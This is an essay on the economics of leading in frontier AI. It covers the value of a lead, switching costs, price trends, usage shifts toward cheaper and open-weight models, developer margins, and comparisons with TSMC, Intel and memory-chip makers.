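| 24 | $42 million | $417 million | 28 million | 278 million |

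The larger figure is close to what Anthropic spent on research computing in half a year. But a lead costs less than that spending, because a follower also has to do a lot of research.

The break-even profits are averages. If the premium shrinks steadily to zero as a rival catches up, it has to start at twice the level shown. If customers take three months to adopt a new model, a six-month lead earns only about three months of premium.

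Aghion and colleagues give a formula for leads of uncertain length:

$$V = \frac{\pi}{\rho + \lambda}$$

$V$ is the value of the lead, $\pi$ is now the yearly profit in dollars, $\rho$ is the discount rate and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which rivals displace the leader. With a profit of $2 billion a year and a discount rate of 10%, a lead that lasts six months on average ($\lambda = 2$) is worth about $950 million. One that lasts ten years on average ($\lambda = 0.1$) is worth $10 billion. Investors who agree on this year's profit can therefore differ by a factor of about ten in how they value the company, depending on whether they expect the lead to last or rivals to catch up quickly.

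A longer lead also becomes harder to justify if a company has to buy it with compute. The delay before a follower catches up grows only with the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, while the cost grows in proportion to it. If a follower spends $1 billion on compute, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and both companies have equally good methods, a leader that spends $3 billion gets about five months for its extra $2 billion, or $380 million a month. One that spends $10 billion gets 11 months at about $810 million each, and one that spends $30 billion gets 16 months at nearly $1.8 billion each. A larger advantage makes sense only if it raises the price premium as well as extending it, or if the company finds better methods that its rivals can't copy.

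Developers may still have good reason to pay for short leads. Aghion and colleagues point out that companies at the same technological level have the most to gain from moving ahead, because competition leaves them little profit. The leader then has to keep investing. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a leader that stops loses economic value even though its AI works as well as before. With four companies and buyers moderately sensitive to capability ($\theta = 2$), that value decays two and a half times as fast as the frontier advances.

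Enormous revenue does not imply pricing power either. Goldstein and Salib sketch one possible future among many, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045, but competition holds their profits to about 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. That would be a huge sum today but a small share of a much larger world economy, and investors who paid for the models would earn poor returns.

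### What can outlast a lead

Customers don't always leave when a rival catches up, because switching suppliers is expensive. Suppose a company would have to spend $600,000 rebuilding its software and retesting its AI agents to switch. If it runs 20,000 tasks a month and expects the savings from switching to last a year, its current supplier can charge up to $2.50 more per task than an equally good rival.

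Watkins sees agents, subscriptions and links to a customer's other software as attempts to turn a model that soon loses its value into something lasting. He recommends that companies limit contracts for widely available abilities to 12 months and insist on the right to take their prompts and test data elsewhere. He describes a developer that offers discounts for longer commitments as "buying insurance against commodification with your money".

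Switching costs protect whichever developer already has the customers, which may not be the leader. A new leader whose model is worth only $1.50 more per task couldn't win over the company in this example. Developers that expect to keep their customers will also compete harder to get them, and may give up much of the later profit in early discounts.

Distribution can also work against the leader. *Frontier AI Labs* points out that Google already reaches billions of people and can fund free AI services from its other profits. A start-up with a better model has to find its users and raise the money to serve them.

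Custom data can last longer than either, but the customer often owns it. Watkins's hospital group has 20 years of patient records linked to outcomes, which no developer can copy from the web. If the group keeps control of the records, it keeps much of their value. A developer benefits if it can use the data to improve its own models, or if it charges customers to adapt a model to their data, which is called fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models the second case. In that model, the developer's profit always rises when its customers compete harder with one another on quality. When they compete harder on price, they cut back on fine-tuning, and the developer's profit can fall.

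Zhang and Zhang think user data could make a small lead permanent if a company learns from the data faster than it goes out of date. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters little in reinforcement learning, which suggests that this condition doesn't currently hold.

A developer can also profit from a lead without charging more for its model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses providers that sell access to their models while competing with their customers in applications. Such a provider can keep its best model for its own products and offer rivals a weaker one. *Frontier AI Labs* describes Anthropic cutting off the programming tool Windsurf over Windsurf's planned sale to OpenAI, though Anthropic later seemed to back down. Withholding a model works only until another company sells one as good, so it increases what the developer earns from its lead but doesn't make the lead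 last longer.

### Who else takes a share

Buyers can reduce the premium by using the best model only where they need it, which is called routing. Suppose a company has 900 easy tasks a month, on which the leader's model is worth $1.50 more per task than a follower's, and 100 hard ones, on which it is worth $15 more per task. If the company has to choose one model for everything, it will pay the leader a premium of up to $2,850 a month. With routing, the leader can charge an extra $15 per task and get only the hard tasks, or charge an extra $1.50 and get them all. Either way its premium totals $1,500, little more than half as much. The leader can win back some of the easy tasks with a cheaper model of its own, but at a price close to the cost of serving it.

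Buyers can also wait. Suppose replacing an old computer system would save a company $10,000 a month, and the company expects a follower's model to be able to do the job in six months without a premium. Waiting would cost the company $60,000 in lost savings, so it won't pay a premium larger than that to have the work done now. The shorter the lead such buyers expect, the less they will pay, so the leader loses income even before anyone catches up. Waiting makes less sense for work that customers need every day, such as answering support requests.

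In regulated work, the developer may have to share the premium with a licensed professional. Watkins notes that a model can't sign an audit or be sued for malpractice. Developers must therefore sell through firms that can, which gives those firms a strong bargaining position.

When chips are scarce, their suppliers can take much of the rest. Suppose the leader can earn $12 from an hour of chip time before paying for the chip, its best follower can earn $5, and there aren't enough chips for both. They bid until the price passes $5 and the follower gives up, leaving the leader with almost $7. If a second company then matches the leader's model, each will bid up to $12, and the chip owner gets all $12. Scarcity can therefore keep the price of AI high after the lead is gone, while the developers keep none of the money.

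A developer can protect itself by fixing chip prices years ahead, as Anthropic has done for much of its computing, but it will overpay if the shortage ends. Goldstein and Salib accept that a supplier with market power, such as a maker of chips or of the machines that print them, could capture the gains from AI. They are unsure that today's dominant suppliers will keep that power, since AMD, Intel and Google are competing with Nvidia.

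## What do prices, usage and profits show so far?

The price of a fixed level of AI ability, such as scoring 75% on a particular exam, has fallen about 13-fold a year, but today's best models cost nearly as much as the best models did in 2023. The rapid fall shows how quickly a lead loses its value. To see what a developer can charge while it is ahead, we have to compare the price of the best model with the prices of its closest substitutes.

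### The price of a fixed level of ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach it at different dates over the past three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

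In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is unusually fast.

The cost of a given level of ability falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. A buyer who waits six months after a level first appears therefore pays roughly an eighth as much. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level, until competition and better technology bring the price down. But prices would follow the same path if developers reached each new level with a large, expensive model and then learned to match it with a smaller one. In that case the high launch price would reflect high costs rather than pricing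 power.

Nils Lehr, a reader of the essay, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy from investors to users.

Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls ranging from threefold on competition mathematics to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates a fall of about 30-fold over the year to August 2026, based on the cost per task measured by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

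Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including expensive models, while Epoch AI follows only the cheapest model that reaches each score. The price per token also doesn't reflect savings from models that need fewer tokens.

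Zhu's data don't establish that the cost per completed task has fallen. But they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they can't refute Epoch AI's result.

### The price of the best model

Most models keep roughly the same list price while they are on sale. In Zhu's data, individual models became only 7% cheaper a year, and the average list price of models on sale rose 7% a year. The ability-adjusted price fell entirely because new models were better than old ones and cost about as much.

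The leading companies' list prices have not fallen steadily over a longer period either. For a million output tokens, OpenAI charged $60 for GPT-4 in March 2023, Anthropic charged $75 for Claude 3 Opus a year later, and OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Mythos 5. If prices had fallen 13-fold a year from GPT-4's $60, they would have been about one cent by then.

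Zhu's results also allow a rough estimate of the frontier premium, here the extra price of the best model over the one that was best six months earlier:

$$\text{premium} = e^{\beta g} - 1$$

Here $g$ is the ability gained in six months, about 0.49 standard deviations on Zhu's scale, and $\beta$ is how much the logarithm of the price rises with each standard deviation. $\beta$ was 1.24 in the 13 months to February 2025, which gives a premium of 84%, and 0.63 in the 13 months to July 2026, which gives 36%. A more cautious treatment of measurement error lowers these premiums to 48% and 24%.

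Either way, the premium roughly halved. Its size is less certain, because Zhu found signs that six of the benchmarks behind the scale had leaked into training data, and excluding them cuts the typical $\beta$ by about half. The estimate also covers the whole market, and the very best models may follow a different pattern.

Developers can set a premium that customers refuse to pay, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Premiums in July 2026 were smaller than GPT-4.5's but still large. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note from the investment research company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) compared seven models on a task that takes 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens.

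| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of one attempt | Success rate needed to match Opus 4.8 at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | $50.00 | $1.20 | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $0.66 | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $0.60 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12.00 | $0.26 | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $0.19 | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6.00 | $0.13 | 87.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $4.25 | $0.13 | 87.6% |

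The last column follows from Rolfes's formula for the full cost of a completed task. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure wastes $17 of an employee's time, the cost is

$$\frac{c + 17(1-p)}{p}$$

Opus 4.8 costs nearly five times as much per attempt as Meta's Muse Spark, but the difference is only 47 cents. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time, Opus is the better buy unless Muse Spark succeeds at least 87.6% of the time. Rolfes assumes that Muse Spark succeeds 75% of the time, in which case a completed task costs $5.83 with Muse Spark and $2.56 with Opus.

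But Rolfes assumed these success rates rather than measuring them. The assumption matters most for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranks just behind Opus with an assumed success rate of 88%. If it also succeeded 90% of the time, it would finish the task for about $2.18 and rank first. Where a failure costs nothing, as in rough drafting, the cheapest models rank first by a wide margin.

### How usage responds to a lead

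In October 2026 The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that developers had become less responsive to better models. According to EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026), a 10-point lead in measured intelligence went with about 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% at the end of 2025. By the same relationship, a three-point lead would have gone with 17% more traffic at the end of 2025 and would go with less than 6% more now.

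The Information lists OpenRouter and Artificial Analysis among the article's topics, so the traffic is probably OpenRouter's and the points are probably from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to about 400 models from more than 80 providers. Its traffic doesn't include ChatGPT subscriptions or companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Its users can switch models unusually easily, so they probably respond more to price than the average customer does.

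EconoTimes points out that the figure is a correlation and counts traffic, not users. The figure also leaves out price. If a model with a 10-point advantage costs twice as much per token as its rival and attracts 20% more traffic, it brings in 2.4 times the rival's revenue. So a small gain in traffic doesn't prove that the leader lacks pricing power. To judge that, we would need to know how much traffic the leader gained or lost at a given price difference.

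*Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), a machine-run study from The Stochastic Parrot, found an even weaker link. It compared the Artificial Analysis scores of 26 models with their OpenRouter traffic over 30 days. The best estimate was that 10 more points went with 14% less traffic, but the 95% interval ran from 50% less to 49% more. That is compatible with The Information's 20% but not with the earlier 69%. However, the study included only models already among the 50 most used. A weak model gets onto that list only if it is popular for some other reason, such as price, so the sample hides part of any benefit from being better.

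Other figures from OpenRouter show usage moving towards cheaper models. 金融界's *科技巨头仍发前沿模型，但OpenRouter前十高性能模型调用量占比由55%降至14%* (2026) reports that the top ten high-performance models' share of usage fell from 55% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) set out to test whether AI companies now supply more performance than mainstream customers can use, and found that about 80% of tokens went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens and 3.3% to those that cost $5 or more.

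These shares exaggerate the leaders' losses. If total usage grew more than fourfold between early 2025 and late 2026, the top ten models handled more work at the end of that period, with 14% of usage, than at the start, with 55%. Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of spending. If the cheap models in Selland's data cost an average of 20 cents per million input tokens and the expensive ones $5, the expensive models' 3.3% of tokens would bring in slightly more money than the cheap models' 80%.

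Open-weight models account for much of the shift. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that they cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Even so, their share of tokens stayed below 30%. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, takes this as a sign that buyers care about much more than intelligence. By mid-2026, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had reached 69% in a single week, according to Tunguz (2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their share reached 56% in August on a competing service run by Vercel, while the average price per token fell by 23%.

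The best models can't yet do everything customers want. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on the organisation's own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Businesses bought better models as prices fell, at least in 2025. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a later version of Demirer and colleagues' paper, in which the intelligence score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

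### The price competition of 2026

In July 2026, three new competitors to the leading models appeared within eight days. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as competitive with Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was competitive on coding and cost less than half as much. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it planned to make open-weight. Big Technology concluded that there might eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three, which would greatly reduce their margins.

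Low prices from these companies don't necessarily mean low costs. Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve, so Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark would both lose money. Meta can cover such losses from its advertising business. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, had annualised revenue of about $3.2 billion and, by Rolfes's estimate, an operating loss of more than $6 billion in 2025. MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier* notes that Meta later offered Muse Spark 1.2 almost free to customers who let it use their data. Kimi K3 depends less on such subsidies because any company can host an open-weight model, but its size makes it expensive to run.

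But Rolfes's estimate applies the same serving cost to every model. A small model such as GPT-5.6 Luna probably costs less than $6 per million output tokens to run, so it may be profitable at its price. Mythos 5 probably costs more to run than Opus, so its margin is probably lower than the 86% Rolfes calculates.

The list prices of models already on sale fell by only 0.3% between January and July 2026. Zhu's ability-adjusted index didn't fall over the same months, although its uncertainty range allows for a modest decline. The index ends just as the new competitors arrived, so it can't show how the leaders responded to them.

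Anthropic's revenue is a better test. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, while the cheaper models were on sale for most of the quarter. So the new competition didn't drive its customers away within one quarter. But the figure doesn't separate price from volume, and Anthropic might have earned more without the competition. Companies may also need longer than a quarter to test and adopt a cheaper model.

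In July, Rolfes wrote that Meta had no frontier model. On 12 October, according to 金融界, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says beats Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on some technical benchmarks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had caught up with its rivals. If customers find that Muse Wonder matches rival models in their own work, Meta closed the gap in about three months, which supports the fast-following view.

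### Margins on serving and losses after research

Anthropic's filing for the third quarter reports an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue. According to Fortune's account of the filing, the company had made an operating profit in the second quarter and blamed the change mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but that was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, which isn't evidence about prices.

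A company can make a large profit on each customer and still report an operating loss. The margin on serving is the share of revenue left after paying to run the models for customers, while the operating result also subtracts research, training and other costs. A company with pricing power should earn a high margin on serving, whether or not it spends the money on its next model.

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The company's research compute had cost about $4.9 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. If that spending didn't fall in the third quarter, at most about $5.1 billion, or 30% of revenue, was left for serving, which would mean a margin of roughly 70% or more before other costs. Without any research compute, the company would have made an operating profit of more than $4 billion.

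Rolfes reaches a similar figure from list prices. If Opus 4.8 costs $7 per million output tokens to serve and sells for $25, the margin is 72%. Both estimates are rough. Large customers may pay less than the list price, and Rolfes leaves out input tokens, which make up half of an Opus customer's bill in the example above.

A margin of about 70% is strong evidence that Anthropic can charge well above the cost of serving its models. But it doesn't show that the lead pays for itself, because research spending at the recent pace uses up the profit. Investors who expect a long lead can treat that spending as an investment and expect that Anthropic could later cut it. Those who expect competitors to follow quickly would see it as a recurring cost, since Anthropic would lose its high margin soon after it stopped spending.

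OpenAI's finances looked weaker, although the figures cover different periods. Rolfes puts its annualised revenue in July 2026 at about $30 billion, compared with $47 billion for Anthropic, and its operating loss over twelve months at $14 billion. MBI Deep Dives found in Microsoft's accounts that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in its 2026 fiscal year, equal to about 80% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in July. OpenAI has other suppliers too. Much of that money presumably paid for research, so OpenAI could still have a healthy margin on serving its models. But OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users at the time, many of whom paid nothing, so its loss does show that a very large user base doesn't guarantee a profit.

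### Scarce chips, brand and habit

A shortage of computing power can also keep prices high, and there is good evidence of one. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and Rolfes estimates that buyers have already claimed about 98% of the supply of fast memory these chips need. In summer 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it".

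But a general shortage raises costs for every developer. It can't explain why Opus 4.8 cost four times as much per output token as Grok 4.5 in the same month, unless Opus needs much more computing per token or Anthropic was unusually short of capacity. The short-term contracts in Anthropic's filing suggest that it did run short and that this reduced its profit. So the shortage probably explains some of the high price of AI in general but less of the price difference between leaders and followers.

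The price gap that Demirer and colleagues found between open and closed models is harder to attribute to a lead. If a closed model costs ten times as much as an open one with the same measured intelligence, customers must be paying for something the measure leaves out. That could be ability that benchmarks miss, or it could be reliability, support, a trusted name or avoiding the trouble of switching. The same study found that most companies concentrate their use on a single model, which is as consistent with habit and the difficulty of switching as with a preference for quality.

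The study also gives preliminary estimates of short-run price elasticity. These are just above one, so a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10% and leaves revenue almost unchanged. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, similarly concluded that many users will pay more for a clearly better model.

If a single developer's customers reacted this little to price, the developer would maximize profit with a margin of $1/\varepsilon$ of the price, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. With $\varepsilon = 1.1$, that margin would be 91%. A 72% margin would maximize profit if $\varepsilon$ were about 1.4. So Anthropic may be charging less than it could in the short run, perhaps because it expects higher prices to drive customers away over time. The rise of open-weight models since these studies suggests that this caution is justified.

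Brand seems to protect a leader less than one might expect. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI chatbots fell by 24 percentage points, while Google's Gemini rose from 7% to 27% and Claude from 1.4% to nearly 8%. ChatGPT lost this share even though it was still the best-known product. Gemini's gains may come more from Google's ability to put it in front of existing users than from any advantage in capability. These figures count visits, many of them by people who pay nothing, so they show more about competition for attention than about what businesses will pay.

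## What happened in other industries with long-running technical improvement?

TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and Apple, keeps 66% of its revenue after manufacturing costs, close to Anthropic's margin of roughly 70% on serving its models. Unlike Anthropic, TSMC also makes a large profit after paying for research. It is the most encouraging precedent for the long-persistence view, because its chips come from a technical trend that ran for about half a century. But makers of memory chips followed the same trend and repeatedly lost money, so continued improvement alone can't explain TSMC's margins.

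### How Moore's law lasted

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who soon afterwards co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he changed this to every two years. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, splits the cost of a transistor into two parts:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \text{processing cost per area of silicon} \times \text{area per transistor}$$

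Each new generation of manufacturing made the smallest features on a chip 30% narrower, which roughly halved the area per transistor. As long as processing a given area cost about the same, the cost of a transistor halved too. A new generation every three years, the usual pace until the mid-1990s, lowers that cost by 21% a year, and one every two years lowers it by nearly 30%.

Processing became more expensive with each generation, but manufacturers brought the cost per area back down by periodically switching to larger wafers, the silicon discs they cut chips from. They also stacked wiring in layers and began to build transistors upwards. The trend continued through several changes of method. AI has a similar history so far, with reinforcement learning and longer thinking adding to the gains from larger pretraining runs.

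The chip industry also planned for the trend. In the early 1990s an American research consortium sponsored a roadmap to coordinate chip makers and their suppliers, and the roadmap later became worldwide. Flamm thinks this helped shorten the time between chip generations from three years to two, a pace that lasted more than a decade.

Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014, but by then buyers had been getting smaller gains from each chip generation for years. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) report in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that chip performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by less than 10% a year after 2008. A forecaster who tracked only transistor density would have missed that slowdown. Similarly, one who tracks only pretraining loss can miss changes in what AI models are worth to users.

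### Eighteen times the researchers

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping transistor density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as a product:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

If the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, productivity per researcher must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years.

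At that rate, an 18-fold decline takes about 42 years, or 21 doublings of density, so each doubling needed about 15% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had never grown, density would have doubled about ten times in the same period, rising a thousandfold instead of two-millionfold, and the tenth doubling would have taken about seven years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady doubling is an odd standard. Each doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as all the earlier ones put together, so it is no surprise that it takes more people. That is a fair objection to the claim that ideas have become harder to find, but the trend still depended on companies putting in more and more resources.

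They could do so for decades because the increase was slow, at about 7% a year (18-fold over 42 years). Spending on compute for leading AI models has roughly tripled each year, according to Korinek and Vipra, and at that rate an 18-fold rise takes less than three years. Moore's law is therefore a better precedent for decades of slower AI progress than for decades of progress at the recent pace.

AI might supply the extra researchers itself. Chips had a mild version of that feedback loop, since cheaper computers made it cheaper to design and model the next generation of chips, but research productivity still fell.

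### TSMC and Intel

As each generation became more expensive, most manufacturers gave up making cutting-edge chips. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies that made them around 2000, and by 2018 all but three had stopped making the investments needed to continue. A plant then cost about $7 billion, and designing a new generation and getting it into production cost about as much again. Manufacturers also need substantial expertise to master each of a plant's many processes, and still more to combine them, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Epoch AI finds that TSMC now makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

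TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, didn't rise as its rivals dropped out. It was 50% in the third quarter of 2010 (TSMC, 2010) and 47.6% in the same quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2019), when the field had already shrunk to about three companies. The large increase came later, when Intel had fallen behind and demand for AI chips took off. The third-quarter margin was 59.5% in 2025 (TSMC, 2025) and 66.4% a year later (박, 2026). Moore's law had slowed well before this, so TSMC's margins rose while the underlying technology was improving more slowly than in the 1990s.

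TSMC's operating margin, which also subtracts research and overheads, was 58.7% in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's was about −3%. Part of the difference is accounting, because TSMC spreads the cost of a plant over several years, while a developer normally counts the cost of training a model straight away. But TSMC would still be very profitable if it counted its investment straight away too. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives quarterly revenue of $46.72 billion, and at that rate the investment is about a third of sales. Subtracting all of it from operating profit would leave about a quarter of revenue.

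Intel has fallen behind in manufacturing twice. It first fell behind after it stopped making memory chips in 1985, and by 1991 it was three years behind the companies that still made them. It then introduced a new generation every two years while those companies took three, and caught up in 1997. Intel prospered even while it was behind, because its processors ran the software that PC owners already had, and the difficulty of switching gave it pricing power.

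The second time was more costly. Intel's next generation after 2014 slipped to late 2018 at the earliest, and by early 2017 TSMC was making chips for Apple that many in the industry considered half a generation ahead of Intel's. Intel (2025) reported a gross margin of 15% for the third quarter of 2024, a quarter with large one-off charges. The margin had recovered to 43% two years later, but Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that Intel expected it to fall to 37.1% the following quarter.

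Intel's manufacturing division has done much worse than the company as a whole. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (LaPedus, 2026) puts its losses at $28 billion from the start of 2024 to mid-2026. It lost another $1.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion that came mostly from Intel's own product divisions (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). The second-place chip manufacturer has to spend most of what the leader spends, with far fewer sales to cover it.

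OpenAI had a similar stall. Its pretraining loss barely fell for 33 months after GPT-4, and Anthropic overtook it in revenue. But OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly again within months of its breakthrough in early 2026, whereas Intel is still recovering after about a decade. Leads may therefore be easier to lose and to regain in AI than in chipmaking.

### Memory chips and solar panels

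For many years, chip manufacturers used each new generation of technology first on DRAM, the working memory of a computer. Flamm finds that the price of DRAM fell by well over 20% a year before 1985. The National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) describes a steady fall in the price per bit from 1977 to 1992. Even a fall of 20% a year would have cut the price by more than 96% over those 15 years.

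DRAM chips follow common standards, so a computer maker can replace one company's chips with another's. DRAM makers earn high profits mainly when chips are scarce. From 1992 to 1995 prices were flat, total semiconductor sales roughly tripled, and memory companies did very well. Then the industry had too much capacity, and prices collapsed between 1995 and 1996.

Having fewer competitors hasn't ended this cycle. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. SK Hynix reported an operating loss equal to 24% of revenue in 2023 and an operating profit equal to 35% in 2024. Demand had recovered, but the company's technology hadn't changed nearly enough in a year to explain the difference.

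Solar panels are a similar case. Their price fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and buyers care little who made a panel if its efficiency and lifetime are the same. After companies rushed to build factories, LONGi, one of the world's largest panel makers, lost more than 8 billion yuan in 2024.

Anthropic's margin in 2026 might resemble the memory makers' profits of the early 1990s. Computing power is scarce and companies are building data centres as fast as they can. If many of these open as demand slows, prices could fall sharply even while models keep improving. Anthropic would still owe most of the hundreds of billions of dollars it has promised to its suppliers.

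### Which case does AI resemble?

TSMC's profits are much steadier than those of memory makers, in large part because its customers can't easily replace it. They design each chip for a particular manufacturing process, so switching manufacturers means redoing much of the design, and no other manufacturer can currently make most leading-edge AI chips. The size of the investment can't explain the difference, because advanced processors and memory both require enormous plants, and only a few companies make either.

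AI models are easier to replace than a chip manufacturer but harder to replace than a memory chip. For routine tasks, many models are good enough and software developers can switch between them in minutes, so the market already looks more like the one for memory chips. Switching costs and differences in quality protect the leader better on difficult work.

Know-how also spreads faster in AI. Chip makers shared a roadmap and could buy similar equipment, but most still couldn't keep up. A rival with a perfect copy of TSMC's plans would need years to build a plant and train people to run it. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can run it on rented chips the same day. Even if the developer keeps the file secret, rivals can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. But copying a model doesn't provide the staff and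 computing power to develop the next one, so in that respect an AI company is more like a chip maker.

The computing for a single leading AI training run costs about $500 million by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, a small fraction of the price of a chip plant. That helps explain why several companies could reach the frontier within a few years. AI developers' total research budgets are closer to the scale of chip manufacturing. Anthropic's $9.7 billion of research computing in half a year is nearly a third of what TSMC planned to invest over the same length of time. If those budgets keep growing faster than revenue, AI developers will probably drop out as chip makers did. TSMC's margin in 2019 suggests that the survivors wouldn't necessarily be able to raise their prices.

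Chips and AI models differ most in how much customers need the newest version. CSET's *AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the same AI application can cost at least tens of times as much on older or general-purpose chips, and sometimes thousands of times. A new chip does old work more cheaply, so even customers whose needs haven't changed have a reason to buy it. The best AI model is usually an expensive way to do old work, because a smaller model can soon do it for much less. The best model's developer therefore depends on customers with harder work.

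TSMC also earns money from each generation for much longer than an AI developer does. In the third quarter of 2026, its newest process, 2-nanometre, brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue, and Nordqvist reports that it was holding margins down. The 5- and 7-nanometre processes, in mass production since 2020 and 2018, brought in 38%. TSMC can therefore recover the cost of a lead over many years. No one now pays a premium for a language model from 2020, and an AI developer has to recover the cost of its lead before rivals catch up.

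Slower improvement would give an AI leader more time, but the chip industry's experience suggests it could also shrink the market for general-purpose models. Thompson and Spanuth argue that specialised chips become more attractive when general-purpose chips improve slowly. A specialised chip that is ten times as good keeps its advantage for about six years if general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, and for 24 years if they improve by 10%. As customers switch to specialised chips, general-purpose chips bring in less money to fund improvements, so they improve even more slowly. In AI, an insurer might build a small model just to assess claims once it no longer expects next year's general-purpose model to do the job better.

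## What evidence would tell the competing views apart?

Anthropic's high margin on serving its models could be the start of steady profits like TSMC's or of a temporary boom like a memory maker's, and we can't tell which from one year's accounts. That depends on whether scaling continues and how quickly rivals catch up, so it helps to work out what a lead is worth in each case.

### Four combinations

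Suppose the leader is $\tau$ years ahead and earns an extra $w$ a year from customers for each year of lead. Staying ahead costs $F$ a year more than following. While scaling continues, leading nets $w\tau - F$ a year more than following.

If scaling stops, the leader can save $F$, but rivals catch up at a steady rate over the next $\tau$ years. The leader collects a final $w\tau^2/2$ from its lead over that period. The table uses invented values of $10 billion for $w$ and $8 billion for $F$.

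| | Rivals six months behind | Rivals two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling continues | Loses $3 billion a year (fast-following view) | Gains $12 billion a year (long-persistence view) |
| Scaling stops | Gains $1.25 billion in total (early-saturation view) | Gains $20 billion in total (none of the three views) |

With these numbers, a lead pays for itself only if it is longer than $F/w$, about ten months. A leader that is six months ahead would do better as a follower, even though its models keep improving on schedule.

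None of the three views covers the case where scaling stops while rivals are still two years behind. Under the early-saturation view, models converge soon, but in this case the leader earns a premium for two more years on a model it no longer has to improve. The premium lasts longer if whatever stopped the leader also slows its rivals.

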